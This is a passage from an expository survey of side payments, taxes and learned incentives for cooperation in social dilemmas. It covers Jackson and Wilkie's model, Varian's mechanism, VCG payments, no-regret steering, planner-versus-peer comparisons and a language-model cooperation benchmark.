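The general result depends on what Jackson and Wilkie call a player's solo payoff, roughly the most it could secure if no other player could make offers. In the public-good game, A could keep almost 3 by paying B slightly more than 1 to be the only contributor. B could do the same to A, so both solo payoffs are 3. These add up to 6, but the players' payoffs in the game never total more than 4.

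With two players, an outcome is possible in equilibrium only if each player gets at least its solo payoff. A player that would get less can cancel the other's offer by promising to return any payment, and then add the offer it would have made alone. The exact condition is slightly stricter. Each solo payoff must be calculated with the other player's necessary payments already in place, because a player may be able to exploit those payments to get more.

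The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 passes this test. An agent that pays its partner 1 to cooperate alone keeps 4 − 1 = 3, no more than it gets from mutual cooperation. Jackson and Wilkie use this game to show that a small change in the numbers can reverse the answer. There are two motives for defecting, fear and greed. Fear equals what a player has to pay its partner to cooperate alone, and greed equals what the player then gains by defecting, before subtracting the payment. Both are 1 here, while in the public-good game greed is 2 and fear is 1. If greed is larger than fear, the player would rather pay its partner to cooperate alone than cooperate too.

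The familiar game only just meets the condition. If the only change were that a lone defector got 4.1 instead of 4, each solo payoff would be 3.1, and the two would add up to 6.2, which is more than the maximum total of 6. Mutual cooperation would then no longer be possible in equilibrium.

Side payments work very well in Stag Hunt. An agent can promise to cover its partner's loss if the partner cooperates alone. The partner then cooperates, the agent does too, and nobody has to pay. Mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium.

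They can also ruin a game that had no problem to begin with. Jackson and Wilkie give an example in which the best equilibrium pays 2 to each player, but both solo payoffs are 3, so that equilibrium doesn't survive once players can make offers. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, give another, based on a lopsided game of Chicken:

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
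|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **A goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The highest total payoff is 3, when A swerves and B goes straight, and this is already an equilibrium. But A can promise to pay B 20 if that happens. Swerving would then leave A with −19, which is worse than a crash, so A is sure to go straight and B has to swerve. A never has to pay the 20 and gets 2 instead of 1, while B gets nothing.

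"Efficient" also means efficient only for the players. Jackson and Wilkie find that two firms competing on price can use side payments to hold the monopoly price, which is best for the firms but bad for their customers. Two firms that choose quantities can't do this, because their solo payoffs add up to more than the monopoly profit.

### Three or more players

With at least three players, bargaining over payments can produce any outcome that leaves everyone at least as well off as some equilibrium of the original game. Full cooperation in a ten-player prisoner's dilemma meets this condition, since everyone prefers it to mutual defection.

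Promises are harder to cancel with three players than with two. Suppose an agent promises to pay each of the others 10 if it defects. With two players, the partner can promise to return the 10, which cancels the commitment at no cost to either. With three, the agent would owe 20, so a partner would have to pay 20 to release it after receiving only 10. Agents can therefore commit to cooperating, and they have a reason to do so if everyone returns to defecting whenever someone fails to make the expected promise.

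Two agents that can't reach a good outcome by themselves may reach it if a third player holds a deposit that a defector forfeits. This can work even if the third player has no actions and no stake in the game.

The result does not guarantee the best outcome, because every equilibrium of the original game also survives, including mutual defection. Jackson and Wilkie also assume that players act individually. If all but one of them can coordinate their offers, they can again cancel the remaining player's promises, and much of the two-player problem returns. Yamada (2003), in *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments*, objects that the result assumes that players can promise any amount, even more than they could pay, and that nobody can refuse a payment.

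### Varian's compensation mechanism

A's strategy in the public-good game worked because A could attach payments to its own contribution. Jackson and Wilkie point out that earlier economists, including Hal Varian, had reached efficient outcomes by ruling out such offers. In Varian's compensation mechanism, players can only name prices.

Suppose a factory earns $12x - x^2$ from producing $x$ units, and its smoke costs a neighbour $x^2$. Left alone, the factory produces 6 units and earns 36, and the neighbour loses 36. Their combined payoff is highest at 3 units, where the factory earns 27 and the neighbour loses 9, for a total of 18.

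In the announcement stage, the factory and the neighbour each name a price per unit of output. In the choice stage, the factory decides how much to produce. It pays the price the neighbour named, and the neighbour receives the price the factory named. The factory also pays a small penalty that grows with the gap between the two prices, so it always wants to name the same price as the neighbour.

Suppose both name a price of 4. The factory would produce 4 units, because any further unit would earn it less than 4. One more unit would harm the neighbour by about 8 but bring it only 4 in compensation, so the neighbour would name a higher price to reduce the smoke. If both prices were 8, the factory would produce 2 units. The neighbour would then receive 8 for an extra unit that harms it by about 4, so it would name a lower price to get more output. The only stable price is 6, which equals the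 harm from an extra unit when output is 3. The factory pays 18 and keeps 9, and the neighbour is left with 9 after the damage.

Neither party can gain by misstating the harm, because each sets the price that the other faces. A regulator has to run the scheme, but only the two parties need to know how harmful the smoke is. In one version, they play repeatedly and don't need to know this at the start. The factory copies the neighbour's last price, and the neighbour moves its price in whichever direction raises its own profit. If the steps are small enough, this leads to the same result.

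The regulator's payments in and out are equal at the stable price but may differ before the price settles, so with two parties the regulator may have to cover a gap. With three or more, the regulator can always balance the budget by passing the surplus or shortfall from one party's choice to parties that can't influence that amount.

In a simpler version for the prisoner's dilemma, each player only names what it will pay the other for cooperating, with no price reports or penalties. In the public-good game, suppose B offers A slightly more than 2, so that A contributes whatever B does. If A cuts its own offer to 1.1, B stops contributing and A's payoff falls from about 2 to about 1. A can't cancel B's offer this time, because it isn't allowed to pay B for A's own contribution. If B offers exactly 2 and contributes, A is indifferent between contributing and not, and the efficient outcome requires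 A to contribute.

This version can still leave agents with a coordination problem. In the games studied in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, every pair of payments that supports cooperation turns the dilemma into a coordination game, where mutual cooperation is only one of the equilibria. This can happen when fear (the loss from cooperating with a defector) is larger than greed (the gain from exploiting a cooperator). A payment just large enough to stop an agent from exploiting a cooperator then doesn't cover the agent's loss if its partner defects.

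The mechanism also needs an authority that can enforce the restriction by forbidding some contracts, although it doesn't need a planner that knows the right tax. Jackson and Wilkie note that each player would gain by making a different kind of offer that is arguably just as simple.

### Several payers

Payments can also fail to produce the best outcome when the payers don't act in the game. Prat and Rustichini (2001), in *Games Played through Agents*, study payers who care which actions agents take, and agents who act for money. If there is only one payer, or only one agent, an efficient equilibrium always exists, provided that agents don't care what other agents do. With several payers and several agents, there may be no efficient equilibrium.

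In one of their examples, a project goes ahead only if two agents both approve it. Suppose the first payer gains 10 if it goes ahead and the second gains 6 if it doesn't, so approval is efficient. The second payer can block the project by winning over just one agent, and would pay up to 6 to do so. To prevent this, the first payer must offer each agent at least 6, or 12 in total, which is more than the 10 it would gain. No fixed set of offers is stable, and the project sometimes fails. If one agent could approve the project alone, the first payer would offer it 6 and keep 4.

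The number of payers doesn't always matter. Prat and Rustichini also let two payers play a prisoner's dilemma through hired agents, and that game does have an efficient equilibrium. With the public-good game's payoffs, though, each agent must receive at least 2 to cooperate, because otherwise each payer could gain by bribing an agent to defect. The payers therefore give the agents all their gains from cooperation and end up with 0 each, the same as if everyone had defected.

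These results depend on who may promise payments to whom. Prat and Rustichini mostly allow payments only from payers to agents, each for that agent's own action. They find no efficient equilibrium in a related example with two payers and two agents. Jackson and Wilkie show that one exists in that example once payers can also promise payments to each other and agents can do the same. Limits on offers help in Varian's mechanism but do harm in this example, so more freedom is not reliably better or worse.

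### Free-riding on incentives

Peers that want to reward the same agent have a different problem. In the ten-player prisoner's dilemma, no single peer would gain by covering a cooperator's loss of 1, because the benefit of 3 is spread over too many players. With $n$ players and an even spread, each of the others gains

$$\frac{3}{n-1}.$$

With three players, each of the other two gains 1.5, so either would be willing to cover the cost of 1 alone. With four players the gain is exactly 1, and with five it is 0.75. With five or more players, no single peer will cover the cost, though a planner would.

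Peers could share the cost. In the five-player game, two of them could pay 0.5 each for a net gain of 0.25 each, but the other two would gain 0.75 each without paying, so every peer would rather be in the second pair. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019) discusses this as the "second-order free rider problem", in which each individual wants the others to bear more of the cost of enforcing cooperation. An institution set up to solve this problem can recreate it one level higher, because somebody has to pay for the institution.

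Learning agents can also free-ride on others' efforts to punish defectors. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021), incentives made cooperation possible when every cooperator also had to put effort into punishing defectors. When agents could cooperate without punishing anyone, those that did exploited the agents that punished, and cooperation became fragile again.

Bargaining over who pays doesn't guarantee the best outcome if agents can stay away. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, add an earlier stage in which players choose whether to join the bargaining. In a simple public-goods model, they find equilibria that range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and even very small transaction costs can upset the efficient one.

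*Confining the Coase Theorem*, by Paltseva and Ellingsen, finds that negotiated contracts lead to efficient outcomes with two players, but that larger groups may provide too little of a public good because some players abstain from contracting. In Jackson and Wilkie's model, by contrast, extra players make efficiency easier to reach. Players in that model can cancel an offer but can't leave the bargaining, and extra players make cancelling harder. When negotiation is voluntary, extra players make it more likely that the others will reach a deal without a player who abstains.

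### Conditional joint offers

One remedy is to make each offer depend on the others. In the five-player game, each of the four peers could offer the fifth agent a little over 0.25 to cooperate, but only if the other three do the same. Each peer would gain almost 0.5. A peer that pulled out would cancel the whole deal and lose that gain, rather than benefit from a deal among the others.

Yamada analyses this kind of condition using the same public-good game. He shows that a simple right to refuse payments isn't enough to make joint contribution an equilibrium. However the players split the total of 4, one of them gets no more than 2. That player can get 2.5 instead by refusing all payments from the other and offering it 1.5 to contribute alone. In his stronger version, payments take effect only if every player accepts every offer, and players can base their acceptance on the full set of offers.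 If A changes its offer, B rejects it, no payments are made and both players get 0. Joint contribution then becomes an equilibrium, and a similar result holds for any number of players. The promised payments also stay within what players can afford, as long as the original game has an equilibrium that leaves nobody with a negative payoff.

Conditional offers have a practical precedent. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points to a compact in which US states commit to awarding their electoral votes to the national popular vote winner once enough other states commit to do the same. Each state acts alone, but together their commitments work like a joint contract. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023) proposes a mechanism modelled on this compact, because most national pledges under the Paris Agreement are unconditional and large polluters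 can free-ride on them.

The condition has to be binding, though. If one of the four peers in the example pulls out, the other three can still share the cost at 0.33 each and gain 0.42 each, so they would be better off making a new deal than letting the old one lapse. A peer that expects this has good reason to pull out. An enforceable contract among learning agents would have to rule out the new deal, and *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* notes that contracts over joint actions can be burdensome to specify even without such a clause.

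### Bargaining in small steps

Geffner and colleagues change the bargaining procedure rather than the kinds of promises players can make. Players pledge side payments over many rounds, and a small cap limits how much each player can pledge for any outcome in a single round. They can pledge to pay one another or to burn their own payoff, so that nobody receives it. All pledges are public and binding. After each round, the players vote on whether to keep bargaining. Unless everyone agrees to continue, they play the game with the pledges made so far.

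This is enough to make joint contribution possible in the public-good game. Suppose the cap is 0.1. In every round, each player pledges to burn another 0.1 of its own payoff if it is the only one not to contribute. After 20 rounds, a lone free-rider would get 2 instead of 4, the same as it would get by contributing. After one more round, free-riding alone is worse than contributing. Both players then contribute, and neither burns anything.

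A's earlier manoeuvre fails because it needs a promise of more than 1, and A can add only 0.1 before B votes. Throughout the bargaining, a player still loses 1 by contributing alone, so no one would do it for one extra pledge of 0.1. If A departs from the plan, B ends the bargaining, neither contributes, and A gets 0 instead of 2. Jackson and Wilkie argued that taking turns would make little difference to their results, but in their model a player can answer with an offer of any size, which the cap prevents.

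Players can also use the procedure to compensate a player who would lose from the best outcome. In one of Geffner and colleagues' examples, that outcome gives one player 10 and the other −3, while the original equilibrium gives both 0. The first player pledges 1 per round for six rounds, which leaves the first player with 4 and the second with 3.

The main theorem covers any finite game with any number of players. Let $u_i$ be what player $i$ gets in some equilibrium of the original game, and let $w_{\max}$ be the highest possible total payoff. For every set of payoffs $x_i$ with

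$$\sum_i x_i = w_{\max} \quad\text{and}\quad x_i > u_i \text{ for every player } i,$$

there is a cap small enough for some equilibrium of the bargaining game to give each player exactly $x_i$. The original equilibrium must be non-degenerate, which implies that a similar equilibrium remains after any small change in the payoffs. Most equilibria meet this condition. If the starting point doesn't, one player may be able to destroy it with a single tiny pledge, and the others then have nothing to fall back on as a punishment.

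The theorem allows very unequal results. In the public-good game, a split of 3.9 and 0.1 satisfies it as well as a split of 2 and 2, so players still have to agree on a division. Geffner and colleagues suggest a default, such as equal shares of the gain. They acknowledge that bad equilibria remain, though these can't be much worse than the original ones because any player can end the bargaining after the first round.

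*Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers* (Kavner, 2026) reports a related result for collective decisions, where transfers among participants restore both efficiency and budget balance in settings covered by classical impossibility results.

Geffner and colleagues prove that a good equilibrium exists, but they don't prove that players will find it, and learning agents might well fail to. In the public-good example, two agents would have to make matching pledges for about 20 rounds before the pledges changed either agent's preferred action. A learner that stopped after ten rounds would get no benefit from its pledges, much as a planner in Escape Room gets no benefit from a reward of 0.9.

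## What must a planner or a peer know?

The players in Jackson and Wilkie's model know every payoff before they make an offer. Planners and peers that learn which incentives to offer start with less information, but most compensate by observing a great deal. The table shows what each method uses during training.

| | State of the game | Agents' actions | Agents' rewards | Policies and learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
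| **Planners** | | | | |
| Baumann and colleagues | Only one state | All | Sum | Parameters and gradients, or estimates |
| MetaGrad | Everything | All | Sum | Parameters and gradients |
| IQ-Flow | All agents' observations | All | Each agent's | Nothing |
| AI Economist | Prices and holdings | Market activity | Incomes | Nothing |
| **Peers** | | | | |
| LIO | Own observation | All | Own | Parameters and gradients |
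| Decentralised LIO | All agents' observations | All | Each agent's | That they learn by policy gradient |
| DRIVE | Own observation | None | Neighbours' | Nothing |

Policy parameters are the hardest of these to get. Agents with different owners have little reason to publish them, and Baumann and colleagues note that agents in adversarial settings may want to hide how they work. A planner can instead fit a model of each policy to the actions it observes. Yang and colleagues suggest this for MetaGrad, but in their experiments they gave it the true parameters and gradients. Decentralised LIO worked with inferred policies, though only in small Escape Rooms. Estimates can also put a planner at a disadvantage, as they did when Baumann and colleagues' planner had to estimate values from play.

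The planner in The AI Economist seems to need much less information, but when its objective is utilitarian, the simulation scores it using the agents' true utilities, which the planner can't observe. Outside a simulation, nobody could supply that score without asking the agents, who might not tell the truth.

### Agents that misreport their costs

Suppose a planner asks an agent how much it loses by cleaning the river and pays it that amount. An agent that loses 1 does better by reporting 3. Economists call a scheme incentive compatible if every agent does best by reporting truthfully.

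Yang and colleagues leave this problem out of their planner study. They argue that everybody may already know the payoffs of a social dilemma, and that a learning agent has no fixed preferences to report, because its reward changes whenever the planner changes the incentives. The first argument is fair for Escape Room. The second is less convincing, because the planner needs to know the environment reward to choose the incentive, and that reward stays the same when the incentive changes.

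### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment

The classic solution is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. Each agent reports how much it values every possible outcome, and the planner picks the outcome with the highest total. Each agent then pays for the loss it imposes on the others. In the version that Ng and colleagues set out, if $v_j(b)$ is the value agent $j$ reports for outcome $b$, and $a^*$ is the chosen outcome, agent $i$ pays

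$$p_i = \max_b \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(b) \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a^*).$$

The first term is the most the others could have had if the planner had ignored agent $i$. The second is what they actually get.

Suppose three agents share a river, and there is time to clean only the north or the south stretch. A and B pick apples in the north and C picks them in the south.

| | Value of north | Value of south | Payment | Value minus payment |
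|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| **B** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **C** | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

The planner chooses the north. Without A, it would have chosen the south, which is worth 6 to B and C together. They get only 4 from the north, so A pays 2. Without B, the others would have had 6 instead of 5, so B pays 1. C doesn't change the choice, so C pays nothing.

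C could get the south cleaned by reporting a value above 9, but it would then pay 9 for something worth 6. A can't reduce its payment by understating its value, because the payment depends only on what B and C report. If A reports less than 2, it only loses the north stretch.

In general, an agent's payoff after payment is the total value of the chosen outcome to everyone, minus a term that its own report can't affect. The agent therefore does best when the planner maximises the true total, which the planner will do if the agent reports truthfully. An auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid is a special case.

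### Where the money goes

The payments in the example add up to 3, and that money has to leave the group. Returning it in equal shares would balance the budget but give C a reason to lie. C would get 1 by truthfully reporting 6. If C reported 8 instead, the planner would still choose the north, but A would pay 4 and B would pay 3, so C's share would rise to 2.33.

In other cases the planner pays out more than it collects. In one side of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, an agent loses 1 by cooperating and its partner gains 3. The formula charges the partner 1 but pays the cooperator nothing, so the cooperator is worse off than if it had stayed out. Ng and colleagues state that this cannot happen if no agent places a negative value on any outcome. The planner can keep the cooperator honest and willing to take part by paying it 3, the partner's reported gain, but it then collects only 1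 from the partner.

VCG also requires agents to know how much they value every outcome, which a learning agent usually finds out only by acting. The number of outcomes grows quickly with the number of agents, and ten agents with three moves each already have 59,049 joint actions in a single step. The planner must be able to carry out the outcome it chooses, but agents in Cleanup decide for themselves whether to clean. Finally, VCG removes the incentive for an agent to lie alone, but a group may still gain by coordinating its reports.

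Under VCG, the authority doesn't have to know the price of the harm, but somebody still has to collect the reports, make the choice and enforce the payments. This makes VCG closer to Pigou's approach than Ng and colleagues suggest when they present it as a way of putting Coase's bargaining into practice.

### Steering learners without knowing how they learn

A planner can also avoid asking for reports by assuming only that the agents learn reasonably well. An agent's regret is the extra reward it would have earned by playing the best single action throughout. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks to zero, as it does for many well-known algorithms. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, the mediator knows the game and an upper bound on the players' regret, and it sees what they play, but it doesn't need to know anything else about how they choose.

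In Stag Hunt, an agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 0 if it cooperates alone. The mediator would promise each agent a small bonus $\alpha$ for cooperating, plus another 3 if its partner defects. Cooperating would then earn $3 + \alpha$ whatever the partner does, and defecting would never earn more than 2. Once both agents cooperate, the mediator would pay only $\alpha$ to each. The bonus isn't essential here, but in some games, without it, the larger promise would only make the target action as good as the alternative.

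If regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds $T$, the mediator can choose $\alpha$ so that the average payment and the distance from the target outcome both shrink at least as fast as $T^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants, that allows an average payment of 0.1 over 10,000 rounds and 0.01 over 100 million. The total payment still rises, from 1,000 to 1 million.

No fixed total budget is enough to guarantee success. The proof constructs players that stay in the bad equilibrium unless the mediator's current offer makes it unattractive, in which case they play something that earns them a substantial payment. The budget runs out after a limited number of these payments, and the players then stay in the bad equilibrium permanently. Their regret never exceeds the bound. These players are unusually stubborn. The simple learners in Baumann's Stag Hunt kept cooperating after the planner stopped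 paying, so a fixed budget was enough for them.

The no-regret assumption may also exclude some ordinary learners, such as a policy gradient agent that almost always defects and so barely responds to incentives. Vanishing payments cannot maintain cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma either, because the mediator would have to keep paying each agent more than 1 per round.

Steering is harder in games with several moves, where the mediator sees what happened but not what players would have done in situations that never arose. No constant limit on the payment per round works for every such game. If the limit can grow with the number of rounds, steering becomes possible again, but the guaranteed average payment falls only as $T^{-1/8}$. At 100 million rounds, that is 0.1 instead of 0.01. Experiments on small benchmark games, including a simplified form of poker, went better. In most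 of them, a constant limit of at most 8 times the range of the game's rewards was enough to bring one standard type of no-regret learner to the exact equilibrium.

### Prices that follow the harm

Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, use a planner that measures the harm agents are doing and slowly adjusts their prices to match. It is an earlier version of the approach that Vasileiou and colleagues take. If $x$ is what the agents are doing now and $e_i(x)$ is the extra cost to others of a little more activity by agent $i$, the price changes by

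$$p_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,p_i + \beta\, e_i(x),$$

where $\beta$ is a small step size.

A factory earns $12x - x^2$ from producing $x$ units and causes $x^2$ of smoke damage. At a price of $p$ per unit it produces $6 - p/2$ units, and one more unit does about $12 - p$ of harm. Suppose the planner moves the price a quarter of the way toward this measured harm at each step ($\beta = 0.25$) and gives the factory enough time to adjust after each change. The price then goes from 0 to 3, 4.5 and 5.25, and approaches 6, while output falls from 6 units toward the optimal 3. If the planner instead set the price equal to the measured harm each time, the price would jump from 0 to 12, the factory would close, the harm would disappear, and the price would drop back to 0.

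The planner never uses the factory's profit function, because private costs cancel out whenever the social cost is the sum of everyone's private costs and a public cost that depends on their actions. In other cases, the planner needs to know each agent's marginal cost at its current level of activity. Either way, the planner doesn't need the agents' learning rules, but it does have to measure the harm. If only the neighbour knows how bad the smoke is, the neighbour has a reason to exaggerate.

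Maheshwari and colleagues prove that the prices have exactly one resting point, which is socially optimal. This requires a single equilibrium for each set of prices and a social cost that curves upwards everywhere. By contrast, they give a simple traffic example in which a planner that follows the gradient of social cost has resting points that are nearly all inefficient.

Convergence to the resting point also requires that agents settle into equilibrium under any fixed prices, that prices change more slowly than behaviour, and that the price adjustment be stable. Maheshwari and colleagues prove convergence for road tolls from starting points near the optimum. In that setting, the planner needs to know only the traffic on each road and how travel time responds to it.

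At the final price, the factory pays 18 for as long as it operates, and the method doesn't determine who receives the money. When an activity helps others, the price becomes a subsidy that the planner has to fund indefinitely.

In more recent work, the planner tries to learn the missing information while steering the agents. In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*, it infers their preferences from their noisy responses and chooses incentives that help with both learning and steering.

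### Learning what the other side will accept

Peers can also find the right payment without asking about costs. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) studies an upstream player whose actions affect a downstream player, as when a factory pollutes a river that another firm uses. Neither player initially knows the average reward of any action, and both learn from noisy results over $T$ rounds.

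Welfare regret measures the pair's performance as the total reward lost compared with playing the best joint action every round. Without transfers, a competent upstream player learns the action that is best for itself. If that action is bad for the pair, they lose about the same amount every round, so welfare regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, $T$.

With property rights, one player owns the decision and the other can pay to influence it. If the upstream player owns it, the downstream player needs to find the smallest payment that makes each action worth taking, which is the reward the upstream player would give up by taking it.

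The downstream player learns by trial how much it must offer. Suppose the cleaner action costs the upstream player 0.3. The downstream player first offers 0.5 for many rounds, and the upstream player mostly accepts. The downstream player then tries 0.25, which mostly fails, followed by 0.375 and 0.3125, which both work. Each offer has to stand for many rounds because the upstream player is still learning too and may refuse a good offer early on. The downstream player then adds a small margin to its estimates and uses a standard learning algorithm to find out which action is worth paying for.

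Scheid and colleagues prove that when the upstream player uses a standard learning algorithm, welfare regret grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the average loss per round shrinks to zero. The payments balance because one player pays what the other receives. The upstream player earns only slightly more than it could have alone, and the downstream player keeps nearly all the gain. Scheid and colleagues also show that the method works if the downstream player holds the property right instead.

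The downstream player sees only the upstream player's actions and its own rewards. Decentralised LIO needs other agents' observations and rewards, and Yang and colleagues had defended this by arguing that rational incentives require that information anyway, but they don't require it in this setting at least.

The method needs an upper limit on the upstream player's regret during each run of constant offers. An upstream player that refused good offers in order to appear more expensive would break this assumption. The proof also covers only harm in one direction, so it doesn't apply to the prisoner's dilemma.

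The method can also take a very long time to produce a benefit. Scheid and colleagues tested it with ten actions over 5 million rounds and found that payments moved the upstream firm towards the socially best level of production. But with the settings used in the proof, the search for payments alone could take about 6.3 million rounds, which is longer than the whole experiment. The experiment presumably used shorter trials, so it supports the method more than the bound.

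Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, extends the result to environments where the agent's actions also change the state. Welfare regret again grows more slowly than the number of rounds, but the player making the payments must explore for longer.

### More agents

A planner needs only one incentive function, however many agents there are. If every agent can reward every other agent, $n$ agents have $n(n-1)$ incentive channels, which is 90 for ten agents and 9,900 for a hundred.

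The planner's single function needs more input, though. In MetaGrad, it takes in the whole state and every agent's actions. Yang and colleagues kept its output small by setting an incentive for each type of action instead of each agent, so it produces three numbers whether there are two agents or ten. Road tolls have the same advantage. This approach works less well when the same action does more harm if some agents take it than if others do, or when some agents lose more by giving it up.

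Peers may need only local knowledge, but LIO is poor evidence for this. Each LIO agent observes the actions of all the others, and in Cleanup its view covered the entire map. Yang and colleagues say that LIO scales well because the work of updating an incentive function grows in proportion to the number of agents. But that is the work for one agent's incentive function, and if every agent gives incentives, the total grows with the square of the number of agents.

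DRIVE needs fewer channels because its agents exchange rewards only with their neighbours. With four neighbours each, a hundred agents would have 400 channels instead of 9,900. Local payments also have some theoretical support. A tree-shaped network of a hundred players has only 99 links, and Helou reports that in later work by Scheid and others, payments between adjacent players in such a network were enough to steer the whole group to its best joint action.

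The experiments on social dilemmas are much smaller than this. MetaGrad solved Escape Room with ten agents, but Guresti and colleagues couldn't reproduce that result. LIO solved the same game with five agents, and DRIVE ran with twelve in Harvest. Tax planners have handled thousands of simulated households, but on an easier problem. None of these studies compared a planner with peers in the same game as the number of agents grew, so the evidence for a difference in scaling is still mostly a count of channels. The steering proof covers any number of players, but its limit on the average payment per player grows with the square root of that number.

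## Which arrangement reaches higher welfare?

In the most direct comparison so far, agents under a planner cooperated more reliably than agents that rewarded one another. But it used two small games, and the researchers who ran it had designed the planner. Other evidence comes from separate studies of planners and peers that measure welfare in different ways. There are also recent experiments with language models, but their institutions only partly resemble either arrangement.

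### Two ways to score Escape Room

Yang and colleagues call MetaGrad, the planner, the centralised analogue of LIO, the peer method. They tested both in Escape Room and Cleanup, but in separate papers, and the MetaGrad study has no peer condition. Its agents are ordinary learners that can't reward one another, because Yang and colleagues wanted a method that would work even if no owner chose to deploy a LIO agent.

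Both methods came close to the best possible score in Escape Room, but the two papers calculate that score differently. In the game with five agents, when two are at the lever, the three at the door earn 30 in total and the two at the lever lose 2 in total. The planner study also subtracts the incentives, slightly more than 1 for each agent at the lever, which leaves about 30 − 2 − 2 = 26. If the agents at the door had given the incentives out of their own rewards, the transfers would cancel out and the total would be 28.

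In the peer study, Yang and colleagues count only environment rewards, which raises the optimum by about 1 for each agent at the lever.

| Game | Environment rewards | After subtracting incentives | Method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1) | **9** | 8 | LIO and MetaGrad |
| (3,2) | **8** | 6 | LIO |
| (5,3) | **17** | 14 | LIO |
| (5,2) | 28 | **26** | MetaGrad |
| (10,5) | 45 | **40** | MetaGrad |

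The bold figures are the optima that the two papers use. They differ because the papers have different numbers of agents, so a reader who compared them directly might wrongly conclude that planners do far better.

Which rule is better depends on whether an incentive uses up something of value. If it does, as with electricity or computing time, welfare should fall by that amount. If it only moves money from one participant to another, welfare stays the same. LIO's score also doesn't change when an agent gives a larger incentive than necessary. If an agent at the door gives 2 when 1.1 would be enough, the group's score is still 9, while the planner study's rule would give 7 instead of 7.9.

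Dividing each score by its own optimum would remove the difference in accounting. But both methods then reach nearly 100% of the optimum, so these games are too easy to show which method is better.

Cleanup has the same problem, since both methods scored close to a centrally trained system. The agents also differed in that each LIO agent had its own policy network, while MetaGrad's two agents shared one and so learned from each other's experience as well as their own.

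### A planner and peers in the same games

Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, ran a planner and LIO on the same versions of Escape Room and Cleanup. Their planner, whose name stands for Learning Optimal Pigovian Tax, sees the whole state and every agent's action. At each step it chooses a tax rate $\theta_i$ for each agent and a share $\delta_i$ of the revenue. An agent with environment reward $r_i$ then learns from

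$$r_i - \theta_i r_i + \delta_i \sum_j \theta_j r_j.$$

Suppose the planner in the two-agent Escape Room taxes the agent at the door at 20% and gives all the revenue to the agent at the lever. The agent at the door keeps 8 of its 10. The agent at the lever loses 1 and receives 2, so it ends up with 1, which is better than staying at the start. Their combined reward is still 9. The formula doesn't force the shares to add up to one, so Hua and colleagues penalise the planner for any gap between what it collects and what it hands out.

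Hua and colleagues intend the tax to equal the fall in total reward that an agent causes by departing from the best joint action. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, defecting against a cooperator reduces the total from 6 to 4, so the tax would be 2. Pigou's tax would be 3, the full loss to the other agent, but 2 is enough to deter defection because the defector keeps 4 − 2 = 2, when it could have had 3 by cooperating. They also prove that a planner that maximises social welfare will arrive at this tax, but the proof leaves out the influence of other agents, so the experiments are better evidence.

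In the Escape Rooms with two and three agents, the planner quickly reached the optimum and stayed there. LIO came close in both its standard and decentralised versions, but its scores fluctuated because agents sometimes returned to acting selfishly. An ideal episode lasts one step, with some agents going to the lever while the rest go to the door. Only groups under the planner did this consistently.

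The gap was larger in two-agent Cleanup. Hua and colleagues first let the agents turn round, which LIO's original tests had not allowed. On both maps, the planner's agents came close to the best possible score, while LIO failed to learn efficient behaviour. When Hua and colleagues stopped the agents from turning, only the planner remained stable.

The version with turning isn't much of a social dilemma, at least on the smaller map, where most of the other methods came close to the best score, including ordinary learners with no incentives. LIO's failure on that map therefore looks more like a difficulty with learning than a general weakness of peer incentives. The version without turning is the fairer test, but LIO did well on it in the original LIO study, so the instability may come partly from the new implementation.

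Hua and colleagues also tried their planner in a five-agent Cleanup on a much larger map. In an example episode, one agent cleaned full time, two divided their time between cleaning and harvesting, and two only harvested. The full-time harvesters paid heavy taxes, and the cleaner received most of the support. They left LIO out of the comparison in this game, so it doesn't show how well peer incentives would have worked with more agents.

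Hua and colleagues' planner succeeds even though it learns by ordinary policy gradient, much like the dual-RL planner that failed in Escape Room. One likely reason is that its tax is a percentage. An agent at the door earns 10, so any rate above 10% can raise enough to cover the other agent's loss of 1, and a planner that picks rates at random will often pick one that works. Unlike the dual-RL planner, it also loses nothing from its own score when it moves money between agents.

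### Language models under different rules

LIO agents and MetaGrad's agents are different programs, so a comparison between them mixes the effect of the arrangement with the effect of the learner. Using language models as agents partly avoids this problem, because the same model can read a description of almost any set of rules and play by them. Researchers can then keep the agents fixed and change only the arrangement.

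In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. They used four games: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and do best by slightly undercutting the other. They told each model to maximise its own points. Every combination of models played every game three times under most of the rules, and each model made about 8,600 decisions.

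Under the contract rules, each player proposed payments that depended on what everyone did and had to sum to zero. The players voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect only if all of them accepted it. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. A contract could require a lone defector to pay the cooperator 2. The defector would then get 1 and the cooperator 2, so each player would do better by cooperating, whatever the other did.

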